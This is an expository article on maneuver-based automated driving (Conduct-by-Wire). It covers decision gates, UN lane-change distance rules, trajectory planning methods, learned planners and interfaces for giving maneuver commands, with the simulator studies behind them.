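Stephan Hakuli and colleagues developed most of the structure that turns a command into movement. When a driver on a motorway commands a lane change to the left, for example, the interface passes on the name of the maneuver and the driver's settings for speed, time gap and position in the lane, but no steering angle or pedal position.

The command goes to the maneuver management. Its maneuver control component considers the traffic and assigns the command to a pair of driving functions, one for speed and distance and one for lateral movement. For a lane change, the first might keep the car 1.5 seconds behind a truck while the second moves it into the next lane. This pairing lets the software replace one function and keep the other. If a faster car appears ahead in the new lane, only the first has to adapt.

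The driving functions receive their settings from maneuver control and calculate a trajectory from sensor data on lanes, signs and other vehicles. They pass target values to the vehicle controllers. For speed, the target value is an acceleration, and if there are several, the controller uses the lowest. If the driver's desired speed requires an acceleration of 1 m/s² but a slower vehicle ahead requires braking at 0.5 m/s², the car brakes. For direction, the controller calculates the steering angle from the shape of the path. The steering, engine and brakes then apply these values, and the sensors measure the result.

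The interface also shows the driver which maneuvers are currently possible, which one is active, and the desired and actual speeds. To produce the list of maneuvers the driver can choose from, the car finds the paths open to it, discards those that the traffic rules forbid, and sorts the rest under the maneuver names in the catalogue.

To find a sufficient set of driving functions, Hakuli and colleagues started with functions that assistance systems of the time could provide and searched for driving tasks that these could not accomplish. A failure meant that a function was missing or that an existing one did not work well enough. They tested the functions in simulation, and only on roads outside towns and without junctions.

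### Waiting, replacing and cancelling

A driver can command a lane change even when another car is alongside. The system keeps the command for ten seconds, repeatedly updating and checking the path. If a gap opens in that time, the car changes lanes without a further command; otherwise the system drops the command and the car keeps following the road. Franz took the ten seconds from a Darmstadt dissertation by Michael Schreiber, who assumed that drivers would still remember their command after that long. At 100 km/h, however, the car covers about 280 meters in ten seconds, and the driver's reason for changing lanes may have disappeared by then.

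The driver can change the maneuver or its settings at any time through the interface. When a maneuver is complete, the car returns to following the road without a command from the driver.

Braking or turning the steering wheel switches Conduct-by-Wire off altogether and returns the driver to ordinary driving. This makes a takeover simple, but a driver who touches the brake out of mild concern also gives up the automatic steering. A later German project, Vorreiter, offered a less drastic option. *Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures* (Herzberger, Usai and colleagues, 2022) describes a steering wheel on which the driver commands maneuvers with gestures and can abort one with a gesture in the opposite direction.

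### Geyer's decision points

On a motorway, the driver decides on a maneuver once and the car carries it out, but a left turn in a city requires further decisions on the way because the car crosses the paths of other road users. Earlier work on Conduct-by-Wire had assumed that the car would make these decisions alone. *Development of a Cooperative System Behavior for a Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance* (Geyer, Hakuli and colleagues, 2011) instead introduced "gates", decision points that divide a maneuver into stages. A gate lies before the place where two paths cross, at the last point where the driver or the car can decide to stop and still avoid the conflict.

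Geyer's main example is a left turn at a crossroads where traffic from the right has priority. The car approaches from the south. The first gate is at the entrance to the junction, and the car may pass it only if no vehicle with priority is coming from the east and there is enough room to reach the second gate. At the second gate, inside the junction, the car must wait for oncoming traffic from the north and check that its exit is clear.

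Geyer proposed three ways to divide the decision at each gate:

- **Display:** The car shows the driver the next gate, and the driver decides whether to go on.
- **Proposal:** The car also suggests what to do, and the driver confirms or rejects the suggestion.
- **Decision:** If the car finds the way clear, it continues and informs the driver. If it finds the way blocked, it proposes to stop, and does so unless the driver commands otherwise.

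The third version makes good use of human judgment when the driver overrules a false alarm and avoids a needless stop. But missing a vehicle is the more dangerous error, because the car will then drive into its path unless the driver notices the mistake and intervenes. Geyer therefore treats the driver's available time as a matter of safety in this version. In the other two, a driver who runs out of time only has to wait at the gate.

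In all three versions, the gate stays closed if neither the driver nor the car makes a decision. The gate control, a part of the maneuver management that comes before maneuver control, then suspends the driver's maneuver and stops the car at the gate. Only the speed function changes. The lateral function stays active, so the car keeps to its planned path while it brakes. When the driver or the car opens the gate, the stored maneuver resumes. A left turn can therefore wait until the gate opens, whereas a blocked lane change lapses after ten seconds. Emergency braking remains available in every version.

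The time between two gates can be very short. A car that brakes at a constant rate D from a speed v stops after v/D seconds and v²/2D meters. At 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) and a braking rate of 3 m/s², it stops in two seconds and six meters. Geyer had assumed that a driver needs at least two seconds to decide, so gates less than six meters apart could leave too little time. He chose to brake gently at 1 m/s² first, to signal the driver, and then at 3 m/s². When he later tested the concept in a driving simulator, people mostly took two to five seconds to decide, which suggests that his original figure was too low.

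To test whether gates could work at most junctions, Geyer built a catalogue of road layouts from German design guidelines and traffic law, and compared it with video from 400 kilometers of driving around Frankfurt. Every layout in the videos fitted the catalogue. He then combined layouts with maneuvers to get 400 scenarios. In all of them, he could determine the number and position of the gates and the information needed at each gate.

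A left turn has one gate or two, depending on who has priority and how many roads lead into the junction. Geyer had also hoped that the same maneuver would always have the same gates at the same type of junction, which would have made the car easier to predict. But always using two gates for a left turn would sometimes stop the car in the middle of a junction where traffic law forbids it to wait, and always using one would sometimes require a decision before anyone could make it. He therefore let the number vary, which requires the car to recognize each junction accurately. He left open whether drivers would find the result easy to understand.

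This applies to ordinary traffic in which everyone obeys the rules, since Geyer excluded lost loads, drivers who ignore priority and failures of the car itself. His simulation also left out sensor noise and bad weather. The 400 scenarios show that the concept is consistent with German roads and traffic law, but they fall far short of showing that a real car could apply it.

Of the three versions, the middle one did worst in the simulator. Two of the 42 participants collided with other vehicles after the car wrongly proposed to go on. Both said they had relied on its display, so having to confirm the proposal evidently did not make them check it.

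### Five commands across town

An invented trip shows how the catalogue, defaults and gates work together. The driver starts in the right-hand lane of a city street with the system on and a desired speed of 50 km/h. The route has no pedestrian crossings, which would add more gates.

| Place | Driver's command | What the car would do otherwise | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street with two lanes in each direction | Change lane left | Stay in the right-hand lane | None |
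| Traffic lights, with oncoming traffic | Turn left | Go straight on | Two: at the stop line and before the oncoming lane |
| Junction where the priority road bends left | Go straight on | Follow the bend | One, at the entrance |
| Side street on the right | Turn right | Go straight on | Two: at the entrance and where a cyclist may pass on the inside |
| T-junction at the end of the side street | Turn left | Stop | One, at the entrance |

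At the start, the driver commands a lane change while another car is alongside. The lane change begins four seconds later, once the other car has pulled ahead. At the traffic lights, a manual driver would brake, stop at the line, accelerate into the junction, stop again for oncoming cars, judge a gap, accelerate while turning the wheel and then straighten it. With Conduct-by-Wire, the driver commands the turn once, before the junction. Between junctions, the car also makes the small steering corrections that a manual driver makes almost continuously.

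With the display or proposal version, the driver also has to make an input at each of the route's six gates, which brings the total from five to eleven. With the decision version, the five commands may be enough if the way is clear each time. Conduct-by-Wire removes most of the hand and foot movements from this trip but much less of the looking and judging. In all three versions, the driver is still responsible and so has to watch the oncoming cars and the cyclist on the inside.

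The driver also has to plan further ahead. Someone steering by hand can turn into a side street at the last moment, but with maneuver commands, the car goes straight on if the driver decides too late.

### What the catalogue cannot express

Suppose a delivery van is parked in the side street with its rear sticking out into the lane. A manual driver would slow down, edge to the left, look past the van and creep around it, but the catalogue has no command for this.

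If the van sticks out only a little, the position setting may be enough. A car 1.8 meters wide in the center of a 3.25-meter lane has about 70 centimeters on each side. With the largest offset to the left, it has nearly 1.4 meters on the right and can pass a van that takes up half a meter of the lane. If the van takes up 1.5 meters, the car has to cross into the oncoming lane. "Change lane left" does not describe that movement properly, since the driver wants to use only part of the other lane for a few seconds and then return. Geyer's catalogue of road layouts includes obstacles that force a car into the oncoming lane, and he assigns them a gate, but a gate only covers the decision whether to go. The driver has no way to tell the car how far to move out or to have it creep forward for a better view.

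Drivers can use the settings in place of some missing commands. A longer time gap leaves room for another car to merge, and a lower desired speed keeps the car behind an unsteady cyclist. But drivers can't use any setting to say "let the van driver finish unloading" or "pull in behind that bus for a moment".

The designers handled this by letting control drop to a lower level. According to Geyer, the car can switch to more direct control in surroundings with little structure, and the driver can do the same to adjust the trajectory. The driver can also switch the system off by braking or steering, and drive around the van by hand. This fallback is sensible and keeps the catalogue small enough to learn. But the car takes over the easy maneuvers and leaves the driver with the awkward ones, which is close to the pattern Geyer criticized in aviation. A driver who seldom steers will get little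 practice for squeezing past a van.

Adding commands would reduce such cases, but each new command makes the menu longer and requires engineers to build and test another maneuver. The Vorreiter project tried to avoid a long menu by letting the situation determine what a command means. Herzberger and colleagues covered eleven use cases with gestures in four directions (forward, back, left and right). A gesture to the left can mean a lane change on a motorway and a turn at a junction, and the car selects the maneuver that fits. The driver has less to learn, but the car can select a maneuver that the driver did not intend. Herzberger and colleagues counted these errors in their tests.

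## How the car checks, carries out or refuses a maneuver

When the driver commands a maneuver from the catalogue, the car has to check whether the traffic allows it. Suppose a driver on a motorway, traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind a truck, commands a lane change to the left. The car first uses cameras and radar to locate the lane markings and measure the positions and speeds of the truck and any other vehicles. The sensors detect a second car in the left lane, 60 meters behind and traveling at 36 m/s (about 130 km/h).

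The second step is to predict where the other vehicles will be when the car arrives in the new lane. The simplest prediction is that every vehicle keeps its present speed. If the lane change takes 5 seconds and the faster car gains 6 meters every second, the gap shrinks from 60 meters to 30. Engineers often express a gap as headway, the time the following car needs to cover it. At 36 meters per second, the headway here is 30/36, or 0.83 seconds. A rule that requires 1 second, which is 36 meters at that speed, forbids the maneuver for now.

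The car could refuse, which is the easiest response to program and demands nothing of the driver behind. But the car will probably have to slow down for the truck, and its own driver will have to repeat the command later.

The faster car needs 10 seconds to reach the first car's rear bumper and, if both cars are 4.5 meters long, another 1.5 seconds to get past. If the first car then starts to move over, it will finish 5 seconds later with the faster car 30 meters ahead, a headway of exactly 1 second. Conduct-by-Wire keeps a blocked command for 10 seconds, so it would drop the command just as the faster car came alongside.

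Speeding up works sooner. The car needs to gain 6 meters in 5 seconds, which takes a gentle acceleration of 0.48 m/s². It then arrives in the left lane at 32.4 m/s (117 km/h) with a headway of 1 second. But it ends up 6 meters closer to the truck than it would at constant speed, and it may exceed the speed limit or the speed the driver has set.

If the cars can communicate by radio, the first could also send the second a request to make room. *FORESEE* (2026), a lane-change model for connected vehicles, triggers such a request when a lane change is "wanted but not possible". In the example, the second car would only have to brake at about 0.35 m/s², which its passengers would hardly notice. This works only if the second car has the equipment and accepts the request.

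### The distance rule in the regulations

A headway of 1 second at the end of the lane change is a crude test, because it ignores what happens next. With 36 meters left and both speeds constant, the faster car would hit the first one 6 seconds later. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) deals with this by assuming that the approaching driver brakes. It defines a critical distance:

critical distance = (v₂ − v₁) · t_B + (v₂ − v₁)² / 2a + v₁ · t_G

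Here v₁ is the speed of the car changing lanes and v₂ that of the approaching car. The first term is the distance the approaching car gains in the t_B = 0.4 seconds before its driver brakes. The second is the distance it gains while braking to v₁ at a = 3 m/s². The third is the gap that must remain, which is the distance the car changing lanes travels in t_G = 1 second. With the speeds in the example, the terms are 2.4, 6 and 30 meters, for a total of 38.4 meters.

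The car must have this distance when its front wheel reaches the lane marking, and under the regulation the wheel must reach it between 3 and 5 seconds after the driver switches on the indicator. In the example, the gap is 42 meters after 3 seconds and falls below the required 38.4 meters after 3.6 seconds. So the car may change lanes only if it reaches the marking within that 0.6-second window.

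Regulation No 171, the newer one for driver assistance, assumes a longer reaction time for the approaching driver in some cases. The 0.4 seconds apply only if the car has had the approaching vehicle's whole width in view for at least a second while moving sideways toward the marking. Otherwise, UNECE sets the time at 1.4 seconds, and the critical distance rises to 44.4 meters. The gap falls below that after 2.6 seconds, before the usual 3 seconds of indicating are over, so the car has to refuse a maneuver it could carry out in the same traffic if the 0.4 seconds applied.

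The sensors' range also limits which maneuvers the driver can command. If the car detects nobody in the target lane, Regulation No 171 requires it to assume that a vehicle is at the edge of its detection range, approaching at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. Under the older regulation, the sensors must reach at least 55 meters to the rear. At that minimum, the formula normally rules out lane changes below about 85 km/h, because a car doing 130 km/h could arrive too quickly from beyond the sensors' range. The older regulation also blocks lane changes after each start of the car until the sensors have detected a moving object beyond their declared range, which explains the odd condition in the Mercedes manual.

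American law contains no such formula. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of cars with assisted lane changes in live traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville in the fall of 2024. In some runs, one test car changed lanes while another drove close by in the target lane. Three of the systems made enough of these lane changes for the researchers to judge their safety margins, and none of the three kept to the UN distances. All three made lane changes that caused the car behind to slow down, and one forced a hard reaction. The tests used only a few cars on four miles of one motorway, but they show that manufacturers do not necessarily choose the UN margins when no law requires them.

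Some regulators consider those margins too large. Germany proposed letting each manufacturer use its own formula, as long as it followed the same safety principle. According to the proposal's summary on the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, the existing formula required gaps that are uncommon in some traffic conditions. A later document superseded the proposal, but a car that requires a 44-meter gap may indeed refuse nearly every request on a busy motorway.

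### Scoring many candidate trajectories

If the gap is large enough, the car then needs a trajectory. One common approach is to generate many candidates, discard the impossible ones and score the rest. In *Merit-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Scenarios*, Medina-Lee, Artuñedo and colleagues (2021) built a planner that does this and tested it in a simulator and in a Citroën DS3.

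Their software identifies corridors, the lanes that the car could reach within a few seconds. It rates how useful each corridor is, checks whether the gap in it is acceptable, and selects the most useful one that passes this check. In a car driven by maneuver commands, the driver's choice would replace the rating, but the car would still check the gap.

The planner then draws paths from a point just ahead of the car to points along the middle of the corridors. The paths are Bézier curves, which are smooth curves shaped by a few control points. The planner discards any path that bends more sharply than the car can steer or that runs through a detected obstacle. It gives each remaining path a speed profile, which sets the planned speed at every point and slows the car wherever another vehicle is predicted to be in the way. A path and its speed profile together form a trajectory. In the published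 tests, the planner created 650 candidates in every planning cycle. A later version allowed up to 800 paths with four speed profiles each, or 3,200 trajectories.

To compare them, the planner calculates fifteen indicators, such as acceleration, distance to obstacles and how far the car strays into a neighboring lane. It combines these into four values between 0 and 1, for comfort along the road, comfort sideways, safety and utility, which depends on speed and the length of the path. The merit m of a trajectory is the fourth root of their product:

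m = (w₁(D₁) · w₂(D₂) · w₃(D₃) · w₄(D₄))^(1/4)

D₁ to D₄ are the four values, and each function w adjusts how much its value counts, using a weight the designer sets.

Medina-Lee and colleagues multiply the values because, in an average, high scores could make up for a very low one. Without the weights, a trajectory that scores 0.9 for both kinds of comfort and for utility but 0.05 for safety has an average of 0.69 and a merit of 0.44. Averaging would therefore rank it above a trajectory that scores 0.6 on everything, while merit ranks it below.

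The weights had a large effect on the real car. It finished the test route in 105 seconds when utility had priority and in 124 seconds when comfort along the road did. When sideways comfort had priority, the car cut furthest into neighboring lanes, because wide turns are smoother. The test track had no other traffic, but the result shows the danger of weighing safety against the other three values. A minimum distance like the one in the UN rules has to be a separate condition that comfort cannot outweigh.

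Scoring many candidate trajectories also lets the car measure how difficult a situation is. In the later version of the planner, a trajectory counted as suitable only if it met a minimum for each of the four values. While the car followed another on a two-lane highway, 3,024 of 3,200 trajectories were suitable. During an overtaking maneuver, 2,832 were possible but only 1,485 were suitable. If the proportion of suitable trajectories stayed low, the software could ask the person on board to be ready to take over, rather than simply carrying on or refusing the maneuver.

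Sampling cannot prove a maneuver impossible, because even if every candidate fails, a slightly different one might have worked. Engineers still use the method, though sometimes only as a first stage. *Two-Stage Trajectory Planning for Automated Highway Driving* (Dorpmüller, 2025) combines it with numerical optimization.

### Working backward from the goal and the collision

Planning a trajectory for every conceivable maneuver also takes a lot of computing power, which is scarce in a car. In *Parametrized Maneuvers Governor for Decision Making in Automated Driving*, Di Cairano, Skibik and colleagues (2024) therefore use backward reachable sets to determine, before the planner starts, which maneuvers are feasible.

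The state x of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as the gap between two cars and their speeds. A function f gives the state one time step later. For any set S of states, the backward reachable set contains every state from which the system will be in S after one step:

Pre(S) = {x : f(x) ∈ S}

Applying the same operation again gives the states that lead into S after two steps, and so on.

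In the motorway example, let S be all the gaps below 36 meters, which break the 1-second rule. The gap shrinks by 6 meters a second, so any gap below 42 meters will be in S one second later. For two seconds the limit is 48 meters, and for five seconds it is 66. The actual gap is 60 meters, so the car can calculate at once that the rule will be broken before the five-second lane change ends. If the car traveled at 31.2 m/s, the gap would shrink by only 4.8 meters a second and the five-second limit would be 60 meters, so the maneuver would just be feasible.

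Di Cairano and colleagues make this choice of speed part of the calculation. They describe a maneuver by a parameter r that stays constant throughout, such as the speed the car is to aim for, and add it to the state. Then they construct two kinds of sets. The achieving set A_k contains the combinations of state and parameter that bring the car to its goal in k steps without exceeding its own limits. The colliding set C_k contains those that bring it into collision with a particular vehicle in k steps. If the maneuver may last at most N steps, it is feasible when at least one value of r meets both conditions:

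(x, r) ∈ A_k for some k from 0 to N

(x, r) ∉ C_k for every k from 0 to N and every other vehicle

Both conditions concern only the present state, so the car does not have to simulate the maneuver and check each point for collisions. The sets are also easy to work with. If the motion model is linear, so that state x is followed by state Ax, and S is the set of states where Hx ≤ K, then Pre(S) is the set of states where HAx ≤ K. The car only has to insert its current measurements and try different values of r. Di Cairano and colleagues call the method a governor after the reference governor, a control technique that adjusts a command to keep a system within its limits.

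In one simulation, the car had 5 seconds to change lanes and could do so in a cautious, normal or aggressive style. It was traveling at 17 m/s, with a vehicle in the next lane 2 meters behind it at 16 m/s. All three styles were feasible. In each, a range of higher speeds took the car in front of the other vehicle, a range of lower speeds took it behind, and the speeds in between led to a collision. When the other vehicle started 7 meters behind at 18 m/s, the normal style became infeasible, but the car could still change lanes cautiously by moving in behind the other vehicle or aggressively by moving in ahead of it. Checking all three styles, with a hundred speeds for each, took less than 7.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

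These results depend on the other driver doing what the software predicts. In another simulation, the vehicle in the next lane was traveling at 15 m/s. When the software assumed a constant speed for that vehicle, the car could pull in ahead by aiming for 25 m/s. When the software also allowed for the vehicle speeding up to 20 m/s or slowing to 12 m/s, the car could only drop in behind, aiming for 5.5 m/s (about 20 km/h). That avoids the one vehicle in the simulation, but slowing so much on a fast road would endanger anyone following. A car that allows for everything other drivers might do will often refuse maneuvers or behave strangely.

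The method proves feasibility only within its simplified model of traffic, and Di Cairano and colleagues simulated it only on a straight road. Some of the simulated gaps were also far too small to be comfortable. In the first simulation, the car began 4 meters behind the vehicle ahead, a headway of about a quarter of a second. To meet the UN margins, a designer would have to enlarge the zone around each vehicle that counts as a collision.

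### When conditions change halfway

After the check, the car carries out the maneuver and keeps monitoring its surroundings. In *Cooperative Automated Driving*, Ploeg and de Haan (2019) propose dividing the execution among simple controllers, each with one objective, such as keeping a distance or changing lanes. If two controllers conflict, the traffic situation determines which controls the car. For example, when the vehicle ahead brakes, the controller that keeps a minimum distance from it has priority. A collision-avoidance controller can override all the others with an emergency stop.

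The car needs such a controller because planning alone may react too slowly. Medina-Lee and colleagues' planner starts a new cycle as soon as the last one ends, but it keeps the first stretch of the existing trajectory to avoid jerky movements. In one of their examples, that stretch lasted about 2.5 seconds.

Suppose the driver's car has sped up to 31.2 m/s and started to change lanes. After 2 seconds, the gap is 50.4 meters, and the car behind suddenly speeds up to 40 m/s. If both cars then hold their speeds, the gap at the end of the lane change will be 24 meters and the headway 0.6 seconds, so the maneuver is no longer acceptable, although it was when it began.

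During a lane change, the car can continue, accelerate further or return to its old lane. Returning is quicker than finishing in the first half of the movement and slower in the second. The old lane must still be free, but the truck is now closer and another vehicle may have moved up from behind. The car therefore has to check an abort like any other maneuver. After the halfway point, finishing the lane change and accelerating may well be safer than going back.

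Under the older UN regulation, until the front wheel reaches the lane marking, the car must cancel the lane change automatically if the gap becomes critical, if it stops detecting the lane markings, if the driver isn't holding the wheel at the moment of crossing, or if 5 seconds pass without the lane change starting. Once the car is crossing the marking, the regulation no longer requires automatic cancellation for these reasons. The driver can cancel at any time with the indicator lever. Amendments to Regulation No 171 listed by UNECE in 2026 add a requirement that manufacturers describe what the car does if the driver stops paying attention during a maneuver.

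Cars that have agreed on a lane change by radio also need a way to cancel it. *When Cooperation Should End* (2026) proposes that they keep predicting the traffic and cancel the agreement when they expect the maneuver to fail. The car first estimates whether the lane change is still worthwhile, then whether it is still feasible. Checking whether it is still worthwhile matters for a single car too, since the truck may have left the motorway in the meantime. A driver would notice this, but the catalogue has no way to record why the driver wanted to change lanes.

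Drivers sometimes break off maneuvers for less obvious reasons. In the Nashville tests, drivers of one car took over the steering several times before a lane change was complete. Mattas and colleagues found no danger in the videos and suspected that the drivers were impatient. The interrupted lane changes took longer than the others.

### May the driver insist?

The strongest reason for letting the car refuse a maneuver is that other people besides the driver are at risk. A driver may accept a small gap, but the person in the approaching car, who would have to brake, has not agreed to it. Radar also measures the closing speed directly, while the driver estimates it from a glance in the mirror.

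On the other hand, the driver may recognize a false alarm, which was one of Geyer's reasons for keeping a person involved. The driver may also have good reason to accept a smaller margin, such as needing to reach a motorway exit or avoid debris in the lane. Frequent refusals could reduce the driver's trust in the car. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) links limited trust in fully automated lane changes to users' concerns about losing agency and about unpredictable decisions.

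Under Regulation No 171, the car must not start any maneuver if it detects a risk of collision, even if the driver commands it. UNECE does not require the system to make sure that a maneuver commanded by the driver complies with national traffic rules. But when the car proposes a maneuver and the driver confirms it, the car must aim to follow those rules. It also must not propose a maneuver if it has determined that others would have to brake unreasonably.

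This makes it harder for the car to respond to a command by suggesting a better alternative. In the motorway example, it could offer to change lanes after the faster car has passed, or to speed up first. Such an offer would presumably count as a proposal and have to meet the stricter requirements. The driver would also need time to read and answer it, while the gap shrinks by 6 meters every second. Delaying without asking is simpler, but the longer the delay, the more likely the car is to move when the driver no longer expects it. The older regulation's 5-second limit seems wiser in this respect than Conduct-by-Wire's 10 seconds.

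A driver who disagrees with a refusal can still steer into the next lane by hand. The older regulation also permits an emergency steering function that may steer against a driver who is moving into the path of another vehicle, but the driver must still be able to overpower it.

This is a reasonable arrangement, but it means that a driver who insists loses the car's assistance when the gap is tight. If the car refused only because its margin was generous, letting the driver override it with a second, more emphatic command could be better. That command should not work when the car predicts a collision or the maneuver would force someone to brake hard. The driver would need to know why the car refused, but Regulation No 171 requires only a visual signal, with a sound or vibration, that the lane change is not going ahead.

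### Learned planners without a maneuver layer

The checks so far assume that the software represents a lane change as a distinct maneuver with a beginning, a goal and conditions, which many newer driving systems do not. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes "action-only" models, in which a neural network receives sensor data and directly produces driving actions. Other models produce a trajectory. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes this end-to-end approach as learning perception, prediction and planning in a single network. Such a car can still change lanes, but no component first selects "change lane left", so there is no obvious point at which to approve or refuse the maneuver.

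Researchers now apply the check to the trajectories. Many learned planners produce several candidate trajectories and select one, as the planner that scores Bézier curves does, but they learn from data what makes a trajectory good. *MindDrive* (2025) distinguishes research on generating trajectories from research on selecting them, and criticizes selectors that do not weigh safety, comfort, efficiency and traffic rules together.

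Wang, Guo and Shi (2026), in *AlpaSafe*, added a selector to an existing model that proposes eight trajectories at a time. The selector predicts a score for how well each trajectory will turn out, along with its risk of a collision and its risk of leaving the road. It discards a trajectory if another is no worse on either risk and better on at least one, then picks the highest-scoring trajectory from the rest. In 525 simulated scenes, the rate of at-fault collisions and departures from the road was 4.93 percent with the selector, compared with 6.41 percent when the car took the first trajectory. The selector runs in less than a millisecond. Wang and colleagues adopted the selection rule after analyzing earlier results on the same scenes, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

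This selector cannot refuse a maneuver. It compares the eight trajectories with one another and always picks one, even if all eight are dangerous, because it has no limit above which a risk is unacceptable. Wang and colleagues state that their rule is not "an absolute safety guarantee". To refuse, the selector would need a risk limit and a safe alternative, such as staying in the lane.

A second line of work tries to show engineers where a proposed trajectory becomes dangerous. *READ* (2026) trains a network to map risk across space and time, and the software can query this map at any point along the trajectory. However, the map is learned and can be wrong.

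Other systems have the network output its reasoning in words. A person can then read and judge a plan, such as changing lanes after the red car, but the words may not match how the car drives. *AutoE2E* (2026) points out that a written explanation helps only if someone shows that it corresponds to the action taken, and that most research assumes this without testing it. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) reports an experiment in which feeding facts from a vision-language model's output into two learned parts of a driving planner changed the planner's choices without improving its driving. *Commit2Drive* addresses the mismatch by requiring the trajectory to follow the decision the model outputs. This restores something close to a maneuver command, which a car could check before acting on it.

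A manufacturer can also keep the explicit check and apply it to the trajectories a neural network produces, because the UN distance formula needs only the positions and speeds of two vehicles. The software would have to recognize that a trajectory crosses a lane marking, calculate the critical distance and block the trajectory if the gap is too small. This checks the gap to the car behind, but not whether the network is changing lanes because the driver asked it to.

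## Buttons, gestures and speech for giving maneuver commands

A steering wheel and pedals are poorly suited to requesting maneuvers because they adjust steering and speed continuously, while a maneuver command is a choice from a list. Franz points out that these controls work worst when two maneuvers go in the same direction. For example, a driver who pulls the wheel to the right could want to change to the right-hand lane or turn right.

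An interface for maneuver commands has to show the driver which maneuvers the car can currently carry out and let them choose one. It then has to confirm that the car has registered the choice, show the maneuver's progress, and let the driver cancel it. Franz set numerical targets for some of these tasks, based partly on existing guidelines for devices in cars. The system should respond to a command within a quarter of a second. No glance at the input device should last longer than 1.5 seconds, and drivers should look at it no more often than at the controls of an ordinary car. The system may miss up to 2 percent of commands but must never mistake one command for another.

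The 2 percent comes from guidance on what drivers will accept from speech recognition. Franz did not consider missed commands critical to safety, because the car avoids collisions by itself. That seems right on a motorway, but in a city a car that misses a command to turn goes the wrong way. City drivers also have little time to give a command. Franz's simulated car could detect things 100 meters ahead, and it had to detect the whole junction, which could be up to 60 meters long, before it could offer the driver a choice. That left as little as 40 meters, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 2.9 seconds.

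### The indicator lever in production cars

Mercedes-Benz and Kia sell cars in which the driver starts an automatic lane change with the indicator lever, which avoids the need for a new device. Drivers can find the lever without looking, and they have to signal before a lane change anyway. The lever doesn't show whether a lane change is possible, so the display has to.

BMW added gaze to this arrangement in the 5 Series it launched in 2023. When the car proposes a lane change, the driver can accept by looking at the door mirror on that side. In UNECE's terms, the driver is confirming a proposal, not giving a command. The glance is a natural signal because careful drivers already check that mirror before changing lanes, but this also makes it weak evidence of consent, since a driver may check the mirror and then decide against the change.

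A lever with two directions is enough for lane changes alone, but not for the full Conduct-by-Wire catalogue.

### From a touchscreen to pieDrive

Michaela Kauer and colleagues in Darmstadt built the first interface for the full catalogue. Its main component was a touchscreen in the middle of the steering wheel. The screen stayed still when the wheel turned, and it vibrated to confirm a touch. Nine icons stood for the maneuvers, including three for parking and stopping that the final catalogue lacks. The screen grayed out the maneuvers that were not possible and framed the active one in blue. A head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, showed only the active maneuver and the speeds.

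Michael Schreiber tested this design with 41 people in a driving simulator. Franz reports that they drove 120 kilometers of motorway with maneuver commands and the same route by hand. They changed lanes 2,636 times in total with maneuver commands, about 14 percent fewer than the 3,068 times by hand. On a standard usability scale of 0 to 100, they gave the new system 75 and manual driving 70, which was not a significant difference. They also spent much more time looking at the input device, because they had to look down to see what was available and to hit the right icon.

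Franz rejected physical buttons because the available maneuvers keep changing, so a fixed button would sometimes do nothing and sometimes do something different from before. He rejected speech because drivers want to talk to their passengers and because background noise and other voices interfered with the speech recognition of the time. Instead, he moved all the information to the head-up display and put a touchpad in the driver's right armrest. The driver drew the path of the maneuver on it with one finger, using an S-curve for a lane change and an arc for a turn. Two fingers adjusted the time gap and the position in the lane, and four adjusted the speed.

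Franz, Kauer and colleagues (2012) then introduced pieDrive to combine the advantages of the touchscreen and the gestures. The head-up display shows a semicircular menu, like half a pie, with one slice for each maneuver currently possible. The driver puts a finger anywhere on the touchpad and slides it in the direction of a slice. The display highlights the slice and draws a dashed preview of the path onto the road ahead. The driver lifts the finger to give the command, or slides it back to the starting point before lifting it to cancel. The driver never has to hit a particular spot on the pad, so there is little reason to look at it.

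Franz tested the three designs in two studies in a fixed simulator, each on 18 kilometers of motorway after a short practice drive. He first tested the touchscreen and the gestures with 29 people, who also drove by hand for comparison. He then tested all three designs with 50 people, without a manual drive. The glance figures come from the 15 people in the first study and the 22 in the second whose eye-tracking data he could use.

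| Measure | Touchscreen | Finger gestures | pieDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the device, first study | 7.4% | 0.3% | Not tested |
| Share of time looking at the device, second study | 10.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Longest single glance, first study | 14 s | 2 s | Not tested |
| Longest single glance, second study | 26 s | 8 s | 3 s |
| Commands recognized, first study | All | 73% | Not tested |
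| Commands recognized, second study | All | 75% | 78% |
| Overall rating out of 10, second study | 6.1 | 5.9 | 7.6 |

The touchscreen never missed a command, but one driver looked at it for 26 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel about 720 meters. The other two designs let drivers keep their eyes on the road but missed about a quarter of their commands, far more than the 2 percent Franz had allowed. In the first study, the gesture system also once mistook a command to change lanes to the right for one to the left. Franz blamed the first touchpad, which needed firm pressure, and replaced it with an iPad. The recognition rate for gestures hardly changed, so the pad cannot have been the main cause. With pieDrive, he found that some drivers slid their finger along the flat edge of the semicircle, which made the software keep switching between the slice and the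 area for cancelling.

In the first study, the display also failed to show that a blocked lane change was still waiting, and drivers often misunderstood which maneuver was active. In the second study, the head-up display showed a red line over the lane marking while a lane change was waiting, and the line began to flash after seven seconds.

For the third study, Franz extended the pie menu past the semicircle and rewrote the software. Twenty people with an average age of 23 drove once a week for four weeks, in cities, on country roads and on motorways. They used pieDrive on some drives and a steering wheel and pedals on others. This time the system recognized every command. Entering a command took an average of 1.05 seconds on the first drive and 0.78 seconds on the last, not counting the time to decide.

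Drivers still went the wrong way much more often with pieDrive. Across three comparable drives, which took each of them through 32 marked junctions, they left the route 55 times with pieDrive and 5 times when driving by hand. In 47 of the 55 cases, they had entered no command. Franz had placed the marked junctions where the car's default would leave the route, so a driver who gave no command always went wrong. The gesture was easy, but drivers had trouble knowing when the car needed one. They had read about the default rules but had no practice drive. Their errors fell from two per person on the first drive to 0.2 on the last, though some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the route, which they had driven several times by then.

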